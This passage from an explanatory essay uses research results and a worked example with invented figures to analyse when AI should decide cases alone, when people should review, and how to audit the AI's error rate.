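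If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without the AI's help. The AI should decide the rest no matter how much errors cost, because it does better on them. The policy with the fewest costly errors was more accurate than unaided radiologists and saved $4.90 per patient, about half the cost of a reading. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI. The researchers calculated these results from the experiment's data and did not run the policy on new patients. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and a better one would probably take a larger share of cases.

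In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such policies on new people. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true.

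In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers measured how often participants were right at each probability and compared this with following the AI. At 50%, following the AI amounted to guessing, while participants were right 62% of the time. Below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. The researchers therefore designed a policy in which the AI decides the statements in those two ranges and people decide the rest. A second stage with new participants compared five policies.

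| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
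| AI alone, for comparison | 73.3% | 0 seconds |

Giving people AI help with every statement saved them less than four seconds. Removing the clear statements from their work saved more than half their time and raised accuracy. On the remaining statements, seeing the AI's probability made no significant difference, because an uncertain probability gives people little information.

The best policy takes 20 seconds of work per statement and is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, or about 21 minutes of work for each error avoided. That time is easier to justify for a published fact than for a trivial one.

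Participants ignored good AI answers mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice. If so, asking laypeople to commit to an answer first could make their overconfidence worse.

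The researchers also calculated that an ideal combination of each participant's answer and the AI's would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the best policy. They conclude that feeding people's judgements into the system would add almost nothing. However, the participants had already seen the AI's probability when they made those judgements, and independent first decisions might contain more information.

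Finally, they estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which, with web search, was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%. If people instead decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions from the earlier participants' behaviour, but they show how quickly the number of cases worth a person's time falls as the AI improves.

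### Where to spend the human time

An organisation can use these results to keep much of the saving by letting the AI decide clear cases alone, asking for human decisions on uncertain ones, and reserving the most expensive workflow for cases where an error would do the most harm. Uncertainty and stakes need separate rules, because an AI's confidence can be 97% even when the patient will die if it is wrong.

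Lijo's model gives a way to set the line between clear and unclear. Checking is worthwhile when the AI's error rate exceeds

time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

Suppose checking a case for errors takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and missing one wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong in more than 10% of cases. That threshold falls to 0.85% if a missed error wastes ten hours, and to 0.08% if it wastes a hundred. An AI that is right 95% of the time could therefore work alone when a missed error wastes an hour, but not when it wastes ten hours or more.

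The organisation also has to know the AI's error rate, which it can learn only by checking cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a threshold, the number of cases it has to check, with no errors found, is about three divided by the threshold. That means 29 cases for a threshold of 10%, 352 for 0.85% and about 3,600 for 0.08%. For the most serious decisions, people may have to check thousands of cases before the organisation can let the AI decide one alone.

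A random sample of clear cases can serve as a continuing audit. A person decides each one before seeing the AI's answer, and if the two disagree, a colleague also decides unaided. This reveals the AI's errors and keeps the record of the staff's unaided accuracy up to date. Staff will notice that the AI's answer is missing and may take more care than usual, so the audit could overstate their everyday accuracy.

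### A mixed policy

Here is one such policy for the 10,000 cases, again with invented figures. The AI can identify the cases that are easy for it, and the person and the AI make independent errors within each group.

| Group | Cases | AI right | Person right | Who decides | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,500 | 92% | 80% | AI alone | 0 |
| Clear, random audit | 500 | 92% | 80% | Person first, colleague if they differ | 42 |
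| Uncertain | 3,000 | 56% | 65% | Person first, AI's answer on disagreement | 212 |
| High stakes | 1,000 | 80% | 75% | Hybrid confirmation tree | 90 |

Over all the cases, the AI is still right 80% of the time and the person 75%. They disagree slightly less often than before, on 33% of cases, because both find the uncertain cases hard. With the same switching rates as before, the policy compares with the alternatives as follows:

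| Policy for all 10,000 cases | Hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 80.0% |
| AI-first review | 250 | 79.1% |
| Mixed policy | 344 | 83.7% |
| One person alone | 667 | 75.0% |
| Human-first | 694 | 78.6% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 886 | 85.0% |

The mixed policy takes about half the time of one person working alone and keeps 323 of the 417 hours that AI-first review would save. It avoids about 450 more errors than AI-first review, with roughly 12 extra minutes of work for each. Compared with the AI alone, it takes about 56 extra minutes for each error avoided, so an organisation that loses less from an error than from 56 minutes of work should let the AI decide everything, if the law and its customers allow it.

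The second opinion on uncertain cases takes 12 hours and corrects only about 28 more errors than it causes. It helps so little for the same reason that the fact-checkers gained nothing from an uncertain probability. The office could drop it and let people decide those cases alone.

Most of the gain depends on the AI telling clear cases from uncertain ones. If it were equally accurate on all cases, the same policy would still take 344 hours and be right 80.6% of the time, barely better than the AI alone. Avoiding each error would then take about six hours.

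The obvious danger is in the 5,500 cases that nobody looks at, since the AI gets about 440 of them wrong. The audit, which takes 42 hours of work, cannot find each of those errors, but it can show whether they are becoming more common. In a normal year, two people would agree that the AI was wrong in about 44 of the 500 audited cases, although the people would be wrong in 18 of those. If a new scanner or a different group of patients raised the AI's error rate on clear cases from 8% to 15%, the number of these disagreements would rise to about 65, which is a large enough change to notice.
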